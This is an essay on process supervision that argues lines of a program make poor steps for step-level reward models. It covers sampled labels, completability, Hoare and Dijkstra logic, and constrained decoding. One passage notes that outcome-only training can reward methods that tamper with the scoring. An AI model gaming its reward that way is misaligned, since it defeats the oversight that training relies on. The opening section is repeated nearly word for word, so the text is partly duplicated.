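# Why lines of a program are not natural reasoning steps for process supervision

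## What process supervision asks of a step

Process supervision trains a language model, or chooses among its answers, by judging each intermediate step of the work. Outcome supervision judges only the finished result, such as whether the final number in a calculation matches the answer key or whether a program passes its tests. A step is whatever unit of work receives one judgement. Researchers developed process supervision on school and competition mathematics, where a model writes a solution line by line and a reader can check each line as it comes. Several groups have since applied it to computer programs, often treating each line of code as a step. This causes trouble because an unfinished program often cannot run, and whether a line is correct can depend on code that has not been written yet.

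### Why judge the steps at all

Outcome supervision is easy to automate because a script can compare the final answer with the key, and nobody has to read the solution. But the whole solution then gets a single label, and when that label is "wrong", the training procedure has no information about which step contains the error. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It gets worse on harder problems, where most solutions a model samples contain an error somewhere, so another "wrong" label adds little information. Step labels identify the first incorrect step and show that the steps before it are correct. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, thought this added information was the best explanation for their strong results with step labels.

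Bad reasoning can also lead to a right answer. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts with doctoral-level mathematics to mark the first wrong step in solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found at least one wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 18.8% on MATH (which draws on high-school competitions) and 51.8% on Omni-MATH (olympiad-level problems). Final-answer marking rewards all of these solutions. Newer models may well have different rates, but the rate rose with difficulty for all the models in the study.

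*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example about a man who changes his face mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model has to find how many masks he uses in two days. It calculates 6 masks a day, then writes that the man "goes out 6 face masks every day", multiplies by 2 and gets the correct answer, 12.

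Uesato's group at DeepMind and Lightman's at OpenAI also had safety reasons for process supervision. Training on results alone rewards any method that scores well, including methods that people cannot follow or that tamper with the scoring. If people judge each step on its own merits, a step earns no extra reward for its later effects.

### From human labels to sampled ones

Uesato and colleagues compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K. One model learned to imitate solutions written by people, and another learned only from its own attempts that reached the correct final answer. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 22.3% and 23.5%. But among solutions with correct final answers, annotators found a faulty step in 11.4% of the first model's and 19.8% of the second's. The annotators disagreed often enough that the ranges around these two figures overlap, so the direction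 of the difference is more reliable than its size.

Lightman and colleagues used the harder MATH problems and collected far more labels. They first fine-tuned the model that writes the solutions to put each step on its own line, so even in mathematics the line became the step partly by design. Human labellers then marked the lines in order as positive, negative or neutral (for ambiguous cases), stopping at the first negative. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

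The group used these labels to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step, and compared it with an outcome reward model (ORM), which learns only from whether finished solutions are correct. The test was best-of-N selection, in which each model ranked N sampled solutions to a problem and the group checked the answer of the top-ranked one. The PRM's top choice was correct on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, and its lead over the ORM widened as N grew. Because the two models had been trained on different solutions, the group also ran a smaller experiment that compared both forms of supervision on the same solutions, with the large PRM replacing the human labellers. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every dataset size.

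Labels on that scale are expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labeled steps without human annotators, by having a model finish the solution from each step eight times and checking the final answers. A reward model trained on these labels reached 44.5% on MATH problems when choosing among 256 candidate solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model, against 40.4% for an ORM. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), annotators and sampled continuations remain the main sources of step labels.

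### Two things a good step can mean

Lightman's labellers decided whether a line was correct and reasonable, given the lines above it. A Math-Shepherd label records whether a model that starts from the line can get to the right answer. These are different properties, and the face-mask problem is enough to pull them apart. Suppose that the model has just opened its solution with one of these lines:

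| Opening line | True in itself? | Can the solution still end at 12? |
|---|---|---|
| He uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. | Yes | Yes |
| He uses 3 + 2 = 5 masks a day. | No | Only if a later line takes it back |
| He goes out 6 face masks every day. | No, it is not even sense | Yes, 6 × 2 = 12 follows easily |
| He uses 6 × 365 = 2,190 masks a year. | Yes | Yes, though a weak model may lose its way |

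The two meanings agree on "6 masks a day" and "5 masks a day". They differ on the nonsense line, which leads straight to the right number, and, less obviously, on the line about the year. The line about the year contains no error and doesn't prevent a correct finish. But if a weak model writes the continuations, half of them might end in an answer about years, which would lower the sampled label to one half. With a stronger model, the label would go back up even though the line hasn't changed.

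If a step counts as correct whenever the solution can still be finished correctly, and later text may contradict earlier text, then every line counts as correct, because the next line can retract it. Uesato and colleagues closed this loophole in their instructions to annotators, which define a major mistake as a step that either expresses incorrect information or has to be undone before anyone can reach the correct solution. The label therefore covers both whether a step is true and whether the solution can be finished without undoing it.

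Each of these ideas has a formal version. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026), which concerns logic problems, counts a step as valid when the premises imply it and it is consistent with them. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) counts a step as correct when at least one correct solution contains it. To apply the second idea to programs, we can call a prefix (everything written up to some point) completable if at least one continuation turns it into a correct program. A sampled label estimates something close to completability, and it depends on the abilities of the model that writes the continuations.

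*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the literature uses "process reward model" (PRM) both for scorers that check the current step and for scorers that predict eventual success. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) would keep "PRM" for the first kind and call the second a value model.

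The distinction is hard to see on easy problems. In experiments by Uesato and colleagues, a reward model trained only on final-answer labels agreed with human step labels on 85% of steps but with final-answer labels on only 77%. Wang and colleagues hand-labelled 160 steps and found that their automatic labels matched 86% of them. But both checks used GSM8K, where wrong reasoning rarely reaches a right answer, and Uesato and colleagues warned against generalising from their result.

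Results differ on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on labels from several sources and tested how well each model could find the first wrong step in ProcessBench solutions. They measured this with an F1 score, which balances accuracy on flawed solutions against accuracy on sound ones.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
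| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

ProcessBench treats a human's judgment of the first error as the truth, so it somewhat favours human labels. The comparison between sampled labels and the judging model is cleaner because both rows use the same solutions, and sampled labels still do worse. The order reverses in best-of-8 selection, but the margin is too small to mean much, and a plain majority vote among the eight answers beat all of them with 66.2%. I think sampled labels are adequate for choosing among finished answers but poor for locating mistakes, which is roughly what one would expect if they are outcome supervision spread over the steps.

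### Scores, sampled labels and selection

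## What process supervision asks of a step

Process supervision is a way of training a language model, or of choosing among its answers, by judging each intermediate step of the work. Outcome supervision judges only the finished result, such as whether the final number in a calculation matches the answer key or whether a program passes its tests. A step is whatever unit of work receives one judgement. Researchers developed process supervision on school and competition mathematics, where a model writes a solution as a series of lines and a reader can check each line as it comes. Several groups have since applied it to computer programs, often treating each line of code as a step. This causes trouble because an unfinished program often cannot run, and whether a line is correct can depend on code that has not been written yet.

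### Why judge the steps at all

With outcome supervision, a script compares the final answer with the key, so nobody has to read the solution. But ten lines of reasoning then get a single label, and when that label is "wrong", it doesn't show which line contains the error. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It gets worse as problems get harder, because most solutions that a model samples for a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so another "wrong" label adds very little information. Step labels show how many of the opening steps are correct and where the first error occurs. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) considered this extra information the best explanation for the strong results they got from step labels.

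A solution can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics to mark the first wrong step in solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found at least one wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 18.8% on MATH (problems drawn from high-school competitions) and 51.8% on Omni-MATH (olympiad-level problems). Marking only the final answer rewards all of these solutions. Newer models may well have different rates, but the rate rose with difficulty for all the models in the study.

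*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model calculates 6 masks a day, then writes that the man "goes out 6 face masks every day", and multiplies by 2 to get 12, the correct answer.

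Uesato's group at DeepMind and Lightman's at OpenAI also had safety reasons for using process supervision. Training on results alone rewards any method that gets a high mark, including methods that people cannot follow and methods that tamper with the marking. If people judge each step on its own merits, a step gets no extra reward for its later effects.

### From human labels to sampled ones

Uesato and colleagues compared the two forms of supervision on GSM8K. They trained one model to imitate human-written solutions and another only on its own attempts that reached the correct final answer. The models had similar final-answer error rates, 22.3% and 23.5%, but differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions with correct final answers, annotators found a faulty step in 11.4% of the first model's and 19.8% of the second's. The annotators disagreed often enough that the ranges around those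 two figures overlap, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

Lightman and colleagues moved to the harder MATH problems and collected far more labels. They first fine-tuned the model that writes the solutions to put each step on its own line. So even in mathematics, lines matched steps partly because the researchers trained the model to write that way. Human labellers then marked each line positive, negative or neutral (for ambiguous cases), stopping at the first negative. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

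The group used these labels to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step, and compared it with an outcome reward model (ORM), which learns only from whether finished solutions are correct. They tested both with best-of-N selection, in which the model ranks N sampled solutions and the top one's answer is checked. The PRM's picks were correct on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, and its lead over the ORM widened as N grew. Because the two models had trained on different solutions, the group also ran a smaller experiment that applied both forms of supervision to the same data, with the large PRM replacing the human labellers. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every dataset size.

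Labels on that scale are expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) produced them without human annotators. To label a step, it had a model finish the solution from that point eight times and checked whether the final answers were correct. A reward model trained on these labels, choosing among 256 candidates from a 70-billion-parameter model, reached 44.5% on MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an ORM. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), step labels still come mainly from annotators and sampled continuations.

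### Two things a good step can mean

Lightman's labellers decided whether a line was correct and reasonable, given the lines above it. A Math-Shepherd label records whether a model that starts from the line can get to the right answer. These are different properties, and the face-mask problem is enough to pull them apart. Suppose that the model has just opened its solution with one of these lines:

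| Opening line | True in itself? | Can the solution still end at 12? |
|---|---|---|
| He uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. | Yes | Yes |
| He uses 3 + 2 = 5 masks a day. | No | Only if a later line takes it back |
| He goes out 6 face masks every day. | No, it is not even sense | Yes, 6 × 2 = 12 follows easily |
| He uses 6 × 365 = 2,190 masks a year. | Yes | Yes, though a weak model may lose its way |

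The two meanings agree on "6 masks a day" and "5 masks a day". They differ on the nonsense line, which leads straight to the right number, and, less obviously, on the line about the year. That line contains nothing false and doesn't prevent a correct finish. But if a weak model writes the continuations, half of them might end in an answer about years, and the sampled label would drop to one half. With a stronger model, the label for the same line goes back up.

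If a good step is any step from which the solution can still end correctly, and later text may contradict earlier text, then every line is a good step, because the next line can retract it. Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem in their instructions to annotators, which use a single label, "major mistake," for a step that either expresses incorrect information or must be undone to reach the correct solution.

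Each meaning has a formal version. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026), which concerns logic problems, counts a step as valid when the premises imply it and it is consistent with them. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) counts a step as correct when at least one correct solution contains it. The second definition can be applied to a program's prefix, which is everything written up to some point. A prefix is completable if at least one continuation turns it into a correct program. A sampled label estimates something close to completability, but it also depends on the ability of the model that writes the completions.

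Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that the literature uses "process reward model" (PRM) both for scorers that check the current step and for scorers that predict eventual success. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) would keep "PRM" for the first kind and call the second a value model.

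The distinction is barely visible on easy problems. In Uesato's experiments, a reward model trained only on final-answer labels agreed with human step labels on 85% of steps, but with final-answer labels on only 77%. Wang and colleagues hand-labelled 160 steps and found that their automatic labels matched up to 86% of the time. However, both checks used GSM8K, where wrong reasoning rarely reaches a right answer. Uesato's group warned against generalising from their result.

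Results differ on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on labels from several sources and tested how well each found the first wrong step in ProcessBench solutions. They scored each PRM by F1, which balances accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
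| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

ProcessBench treats a human's judgement of the first error as the truth, so it somewhat favours human labels. The comparison between sampled labels and the judging model is cleaner because both rows use the same solutions, and sampled labels still do worse. The order reverses in best-of-8 selection, but the margin is too small to make much of, and a plain majority vote among the eight answers got 66.2%, beating selection with any of these kinds of label. Sampled labels seem adequate for picking finished answers but poor at locating mistakes, roughly as one would expect if they are outcome supervision spread over the steps.

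### Scores, sampled labels and selection

Write $s_t$ for the problem together with the first $t$ steps of a solution. A PRM is a function $f$ that gives this prefix a score, usually between 0 and 1:

$$r_t = f(s_t)$$

To make a training target for $r_t$ without human labellers, a policy, meaning the model that writes the solution or the continuations, completes the prefix $K$ times. The sampled label is the share of completions that succeed:

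$$\hat r_t = \frac{\text{number of correct completions of } s_t}{K}$$

If six of eight completions from a step succeed, the step's label is 0.75. Math-Shepherd's PRM was trained on a cruder label, which is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. Those labels became less accurate as the number of completions rose above four, probably because more tries give a bad step more chances to succeed by luck.

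For best-of-N selection the step scores have to collapse into one number per solution. In work on code, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *FunPRM*, give the usual rule as the mean over the $T$ steps, and the candidate with the highest mean wins:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(s_t)$$

Lightman's group combined step scores by multiplying them, and Math-Shepherd used the lowest one. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which also tried Python programs with each line as a step, found both rules weak when the labels came from sampling. An imperfect policy can fail even from a good prefix, so a low score is poor evidence of a bad step. Taking the highest score worked better. Multiplying also gives longer solutions lower scores. If every step scores 0.95, a five-step solution gets 0.77 and a forty-step one gets 0.13.

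For a program, "correct" in these formulas means that it passes its tests. Studies of code mostly report pass@1, the share of problems solved by the one program submitted, on a handful of benchmarks. HumanEval has 164 short Python functions to write from a signature and a description. MBPP has entry-level Python exercises, each with a visible test case that specifies the function's format and hidden ones that decide the result. APPS has 10,000 problems from programming-practice and contest sites, from introductory to competition level. LiveCodeBench keeps adding recent contest problems, so that models are less likely to have been trained on them. LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems) is a newer set written to be harder than HumanEval and MBPP.

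### What a usable step needs

Some units of work cannot be usefully labeled. For a step to be usable, a judge must be able to assess it when it appears, later text must not change its label, and it must be small enough for its label to show where an error is.

Steps in school arithmetic are easy to assess. A judge can check the claim "He uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day" using only the question and the lines above it. Steps in more advanced mathematics are harder to assess. The ProcessBench annotators hesitated when they were unsure how to approach a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions, but the group still discarded about 30% of the solutions being annotated because too few annotators agreed. Steps that follow a mistake are also hard to assess. If one step computes x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra below it may follow every rule but use the wrong number, which is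 why labels normally stop at the first error.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, base their training method on stability, meaning that once a prefix contains an error, every extension of it contains that error too. No later line makes 3 + 2 the right sum for the masks. They state this for reasoning that doesn't go back to correct itself, and treat self-correction separately. They also object to sampled labels for this reason, because the score reflects how the continuations turn out and not whether the step is right. The labelling prompt in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) is consistent with stability, even though it shows the judge the rest of the solution and tells it to mark a step incorrect if later reasoning had to repair it. The later text only helps the judge notice a flaw that was already present. A label would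 be unstable if later text could create or remove the flaw.

A single label on a whole solution is just outcome supervision, and smaller steps locate errors better. Smaller steps also require more completions, since eight for each of forty steps come to 320 per solution. Steps can be too small, though, because a fragment such as "He uses 3 ×" would locate an error very precisely but give a judge nothing to assess. Zheng and colleagues found that blank lines, the usual divider, cut some models' solutions into short, logically incomplete fragments and left others in long paragraphs with several inferences in each, so they had a language model put the breaks in again.

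## What can be said about an unfinished program

Running a finished program on test inputs shows whether its results are right, which is a better check than most arithmetic solutions get. But process supervision requires judging a program while a model is still writing it, when running the code shows very little.

### Running a prefix

Take a function that looks through a sorted list `a` for the first position whose value is at least `x`, and returns the length of the list if there is no such value. Positions count from 0, so for the list [1, 3] and x = 5 the answer is 2. Suppose a model has written three lines:

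```python
def first_at_least(a, x):
    lo = 0
    hi = len(a)
```

A program can fail to load or fail its tests at several points while it is being written, even if it ends up correct. Suppose a model has written the start of a function but not its `return` statement. Python accepts the code, but the function returns None, Python's empty value, and fails every test, although nothing in it is wrong. If the model adds `while lo < hi:`, which opens a loop, Python rejects the whole file because a loop needs a body. If the model then fills the body with a call to a helper function that it hasn't written yet, the file loads again, but any test that reaches the call stops with an error.

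A C program can't run until a compiler has translated it. Earlier systems for small languages guided a model with the intermediate results of its half-written program. Chen, Song and Tian (2021), in *Latent Execution for Neural Program Synthesis*, point out that this doesn't carry over to C, where those results exist only once the program is complete. Zhang and colleagues, in *FunPRM*, deny that a rival scorer called CodePRM is a process reward model, because it needs execution results and a partial program has none.

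A script could close the open blocks and add a `return` so that the prefix runs. The tests would then measure the patch along with the prefix, including behaviour that the author never meant to be final. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, builds a program for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, x and y, in stages. His first version subtracts y from x as long as x is larger. This is not enough, so he adds a step that subtracts x from y as long as y is larger. With x = 4 and y = 6, the first version stops at once with the answer 4, and the finished program gives 2. The first version would have failed a test, yet he keeps all of it and only adds to it.

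### A line whose correctness depends on later lines

The search function has a standard solution, binary search, which looks at the middle of the remaining range and discards the half that cannot contain the answer. Here is one correct version:

```python
def first_at_least(a, x):
    lo = 0
    hi = len(a)
    while lo < hi:
        mid = (lo + hi) // 2
        if a[mid] < x:
            lo = mid + 1
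        else:
            hi = mid
    return lo
```

Another correct version differs in three lines. It starts with `hi = len(a) - 1`, loops `while lo <= hi`, and sets `hi = mid - 1`. Programmers use both, and mixing them up is a common bug. On [1, 3] with x = 5, the four combinations do this:

| Third line | Loop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `hi = len(a)` | while `lo < hi`, sets `hi = mid` | 2, correct |
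| `hi = len(a) - 1` | while `lo <= hi`, sets `hi = mid - 1` | 2, correct |
| `hi = len(a)` | while `lo <= hi`, sets `hi = mid - 1` | Reads `a[2]`, which doesn't exist, and crashes |
| `hi = len(a) - 1` | while `lo < hi`, sets `hi = mid` | 1, wrong |

In the last row, `hi` starts at 1. The loop compares the 1 at position 0 with 5 and, because 1 is smaller, sets `lo` to 1. Now `lo` equals `hi`, so the loop ends without checking the 3, and the function returns 1.

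A judge who has seen only the first three lines therefore can't say whether `hi = len(a) - 1` is right. More skill wouldn't help, and the specification (the statement of what the function must do) is already complete. By contrast, the step "He uses 3 + 2 = 5 masks a day" is wrong whatever the next line is.

Both mixed versions also return the right answer whenever the list contains a large enough value. A test suite in which every list contains such a value would pass the wrong version in the last row along with the correct ones.

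It is surprisingly hard to say where the mixed programs go wrong. Take the one that returned 1, and stop just before its last line. The program is still fine, in the sense that one can finish it correctly with

```python
    return lo + 1 if a and a[lo] < x else lo
```

which checks the one position that the loop skipped. So if a step is wrong when it makes a correct finish impossible, the faulty step is `return lo`. But that line appears word for word in both correct versions. Most programmers would instead blame the third line, or the loop, and either repair works.

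The crashing program's loop runs once even on an empty list and reads `a[0]`, so once the line `if a[mid] < x:` is written, nothing later in the function can prevent the crash. That line is also in both correct versions. If the specification rules out empty lists, adding a line inside the loop to stop when `lo` reaches the end of the list would fix the program.

### Preconditions and invariants

Logicians of programming worked out the general form of this long before language models. In Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), the basic statement is

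$$P\,\{Q\}\,R$$

which means that if condition P holds before program Q runs, then R holds when Q finishes. P is a precondition. To join two pieces of program, Hoare has a rule of composition: if the first piece guarantees exactly the condition that the second piece needs, then the two together produce the second piece's result. For loops he has a rule of iteration:

$$\text{if } P \wedge B\,\{S\}\,P \quad\text{then}\quad P\,\{\text{while } B \text{ do } S\}\,\neg B \wedge P$$

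Here B is the loop's condition and S its body. If every pass through S keeps P true, then P is still true and B is false when the loop ends. Programmers call such a P a loop invariant. The rule does not guarantee that the loop ends, a gap Hoare acknowledges.

In binary search, the invariant of the loop that runs while `lo < hi` is that every value before position `lo` is less than x and every value from position `hi` onward is at least x. When the loop ends, `lo` and `hi` are equal, so `lo` is the answer. Setting `hi = len(a)` before the loop makes the invariant true because there are no values from that position onward. Setting `hi = len(a) - 1` would require the last value to be at least x, which is false for [1, 3] with x = 5.

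The other loop has a slightly different invariant, in which the values *after* position `hi` are at least x and `hi` is less than the length of the list. For this loop, `hi = len(a) - 1` is right, and `hi = len(a)` breaks the second condition. So the third line has to make the invariant true, and the loop that follows determines which invariant that is.

Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with `r := x` and `q := 0`, then subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q until r is smaller than y. The first five lines of his twelve-line proof establish that x = r + y × q after the two opening assignments. Other facts also hold at that point, such as q = 0, but the proof uses this equation because the loop preserves it. Nobody could have picked it out from the opening assignments alone.

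Dijkstra's version makes the direction of dependence explicit. He defines wp(S, R), the weakest precondition, as the exact condition under which running S is certain to finish with R true. Suppose that R requires m to be the larger of x and y, and S is the assignment `m := x`. Then wp(S, R) works out as x ≥ y, so the assignment is correct in just those cases. For two pieces in sequence, his rule is

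$$wp(S_1; S_2,\; R) = wp(S_1,\; wp(S_2, R))$$

Let $S_1$ be a prefix that consists of whole statements, $S_2$ the rest of the program and R the specification. $S_1$ is correct if it establishes wp($S_2$, R), the weakest precondition under which $S_2$ satisfies R. This condition depends on $S_2$, so it is undefined until $S_2$ is written.

Dijkstra recommends choosing the loop invariant first, then writing opening lines that make it true, then a loop that keeps it true. A judge who knew the invariant could assess `hi = len(a) - 1` as soon as it appeared. But Dijkstra says finding the invariant is the part of the work that takes "invention". If a model writes the code without stating an invariant, the judge has to guess which one the code is meant to maintain.

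### Whether a correct finish is still possible

If nobody can say whether a line is right, perhaps one can at least say whether it leaves a correct program within reach. That is completability, and researchers have studied it closely for a different purpose. In constrained decoding, a checker watches a model write and blocks any next token (a word or part of a word) after which no valid program is possible. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, define the set of acceptable prefixes for a language L as

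$$L^p = \{\, s \mid \exists s' : s \circ s' \in L \,\}$$

that is, every text s to which one can append some s′ and get a member of L. In their work L contains the programs that obey a language's typing rules, which stop a programmer from, say, calling a number as if it were a function. An ordinary type checker can't do this job, because it judges whole programs and rejects good prefixes along with bad ones.

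*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates when a prefix is dead, meaning that it has no valid completion, with the toy task of writing a sum of odd integers whose total is even. The prefix `1+2` can still be completed, even though 2 is even, because the model can go on to write `1+221`. The prefix `1+2+` is dead because the 2 can no longer be extended. The paper also notes that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every prefix and every rule whether a valid completion exists, even when the rule is easy to check on a finished program. The paper's tool relies on approximations.

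Even where a checker works, the point at which a prefix can no longer be completed into a valid program may not be the place that needs fixing. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in Rust, a language that forbids a program to change data while another variable that refers to it is still in use. A model writes a function whose second line makes `tag` refer to the header of a message. Line 3 deletes the header, which is legal as long as nothing uses `tag` again. Line 4 begins `let prio = tag`, which is still fine because those three letters could be the start of a longer name that the model will define later. Once the model types a full stop after `tag`, no continuation can make the program valid. The natural repair is on line 2, where `tag` should be a copy of the header.

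For process supervision, L would have to contain the programs that pass their tests, and completability would then barely separate good prefixes from bad ones, at least in Python. This is an inference from Python's rules and has not been tested by experiment. When a Python file defines the same function twice, the later definition replaces the earlier one. Tests usually load the whole file and then call the function by name. So a model can write nonsense inside `first_at_least`, close the function, write `def first_at_least(a, x):` again with a correct body, and pass every test. Almost any prefix that Python can still parse is therefore completable. The exceptions are prefixes that cause a failure as the file loads, such as an infinite loop outside any function, or a wrong line of output in a contest problem where the judge reads what the program prints.

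C and Rust don't allow a second definition of the same function in this way, but a later assignment can still overwrite an earlier one, so `hi = len(a) - 1` followed by `hi = len(a)` does no harm.

Completability works better for constrained decoding with typing rules than for judging a program's behaviour. Later code can make a faulty function harmless by never calling it, but the compiler still finds a type error in a function that no test calls.

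One could count a line as wrong if the model must undo it to reach a correct program, as Uesato and colleagues did for mathematics. This would close the loophole of second definitions, but it wouldn't help with the binary search that returned 1, because the altered `return` line fixed that program without undoing anything. All nine lines before the `return` would still be labeled "correct".

There may also be a correct continuation that no model is likely to write. In the Rust example, a constrained decoder would block the full stop after `tag` and leave the model to continue with a variable name not yet defined. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) reran Mündler's type checker on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, with the same six models Mündler and colleagues used and ten runs per setting. The checker wrongly rejects some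 valid programs, including those that refer to a function before defining it. On HumanEval at the lowest temperature, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 solved 82.3% of problems without the checker and 72.3% with it. Mündler and colleagues had reported relative gains of 3.5% to 5.5% from the same method, so the evidence on its overall value conflicts. When Biagiola's group used a syntax checker that rejected no valid program, the constraint helped, by up to 54% for the smallest model.

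### What sampling measures

Since nobody can compute completability exactly, researchers estimate it by sampling, as Math-Shepherd did for mathematics. In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) define a code prefix as correct if some continuation, "by any means", turns it into a program that passes all its tests. In practice, they sample 20 continuations from the current policy and label the prefix correct if at least one passes.

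Suppose that a share p of the policy's continuations from some prefix would pass. All 20 samples fail with probability

$$(1-p)^{20}$$

and the prefix then gets the label "incorrect" although a correct finish exists.

| Share of continuations that pass (p) | Chance that all 20 fail | Samples needed for a 95% chance of at least one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 0.36 | 59 |
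| 0.01 | 0.82 | 299 |

These errors fall mostly on hard problems. If a policy solves a problem one time in twenty, p is 0.05 before it writes any code, and this method labels the empty prefix "incorrect" 36% of the time. The opposite error also occurs. If a line contains a real bug but the policy works around it in one continuation out of twenty, the method has a 64% chance of labeling the line "correct".

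Zhang and colleagues' *FunPRM* records the share of continuations that pass, which avoids the sharp cut-off between no passes and one. But the estimate is rough. With eight samples and a true share of one half, it is typically off by about 0.18. More samples would reduce that error, but the share would still depend as much on the policy that generates the continuations as on the prefix.

Suppose one policy nearly always writes the loop `while lo < hi` and another nearly always writes `while lo <= hi`. Given the same prefix ending in `hi = len(a) - 1`, the second policy will mostly finish the program correctly and the first will mostly fail, so the same line in answer to the same problem gets opposite labels. Training can also reverse the label for a single policy by changing its habits.

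This dependence on the policy is partly useful. In Python, almost any prefix can be completed into a correct program, because a later definition can replace a bad function. Policies rarely do this, so labels from sampled completions don't mark every prefix as correct. Dai and colleagues call the label a "hard" value estimate. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the reward a policy can expect to collect from there, so the label is a crude forecast of whether this policy will succeed.

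Completability and sampled labels also behave differently as a program grows. If a prefix plus one more line is completable, then the prefix without that line is completable too, since one possible continuation begins with the line. Completability can therefore go from yes to no as the text gets longer, but never back. The policy's chance of success follows another rule. Write p(s) for the chance from prefix s, and π(t | s) for the probability that the policy writes t as its next line. Then

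$$p(s) = \sum_t \pi(t \mid s)\; p(s \circ t)$$

so the chance now is the average of the chances after each possible next line. Unless every next line leaves the same chance, some lines raise it and others lower it. For example, a policy might be about to write either a good idea, after which it succeeds 90% of the time, or a poor one, after which it succeeds 10% of the time. If the two are equally likely, p is 0.5 now and will be 0.9 or 0.1 one line later, and the program may be completable throughout.

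With 20 samples, a label can change from "incorrect" to "correct" as lines are added. A prefix with p = 0.05 may be labeled "incorrect", and a helpful next line may then raise p to 0.6 and change the label to "correct". Dai and colleagues save computation by testing prefixes at midpoints and assuming a single switch from correct to incorrect. This assumption is true of completability but only roughly true of their labels.

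### Where unfinished work can run

Some languages make it easy to run part of a program. If a program made of drawing commands is stopped after the third command, the result is a picture of the first three shapes. Karel, a teaching language in which short programs steer a robot around a grid, is similar. Chen and colleagues note that it is feasible to write an interpreter that runs Karel line by line.

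*Write, Execute, Assess* (2019) runs unfinished programs to guide program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a specification such as a set of example inputs and outputs. One model proposes the next piece of code, an interpreter runs the partial program, and a second model estimates from the result how promising it is. The search found programs faster and more reliably than it did without the interpreter and the second model. Even though the code runs at every step, the interpreter supplies only the program's current state, so a trained model is still needed to predict whether that state will lead to success.

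Other researchers have tried to approximate the execution of code that can't run. The method in *Representing Partial Programs with Blended Abstract Semantics* (2020) executes the finished parts of a program and uses a learned approximation for the gaps. Chen and colleagues trained a network to imitate the execution of partial C programs. The meaning of half a C program isn't always well defined, so they had no correct intermediate results to train it on. They could only require that the final state match the expected output once the program was complete. With this network, their system solved 55.2% of test problems, around 20 points more than systems without one, but the programs were only tens of tokens long and made no library calls.

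Ordinary data work also has pieces that can be run separately. Analysts often write Python in notebooks, which divide the code into cells that run one at a time and leave their variables in memory. A long database query in SQL can be a chain of named subqueries, and an analyst can run each one (together with those it draws on) and look at the resulting table. These units are larger than a line and each produces a complete result, but whether that result is right may depend on what comes later. For example, a cell that removes every customer with no recorded age runs without error, but it is a mistake if the next cell is meant to count all customers.

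### Where a checker can read unfinished work

A checker doesn't always need to run the code. Hazel, a research programming environment, lets a programmer leave typed holes, which are gaps where the system knows what kind of value belongs, and works out types and partial results around them. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues do something similar for Rust by closing the open blocks of a partial program, putting placeholders of the right type where code is missing, and passing the result to the ordinary Rust compiler. They aimed never to reject a prefix that has a valid continuation, because a false alarm makes a model throw away good code. This meant accepting some prefixes that have no valid continuation, since a later check can still catch those errors. Across seven models and two kinds of Rust task, the early feedback reduced compile errors and raised the share of working programs in most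 configurations.

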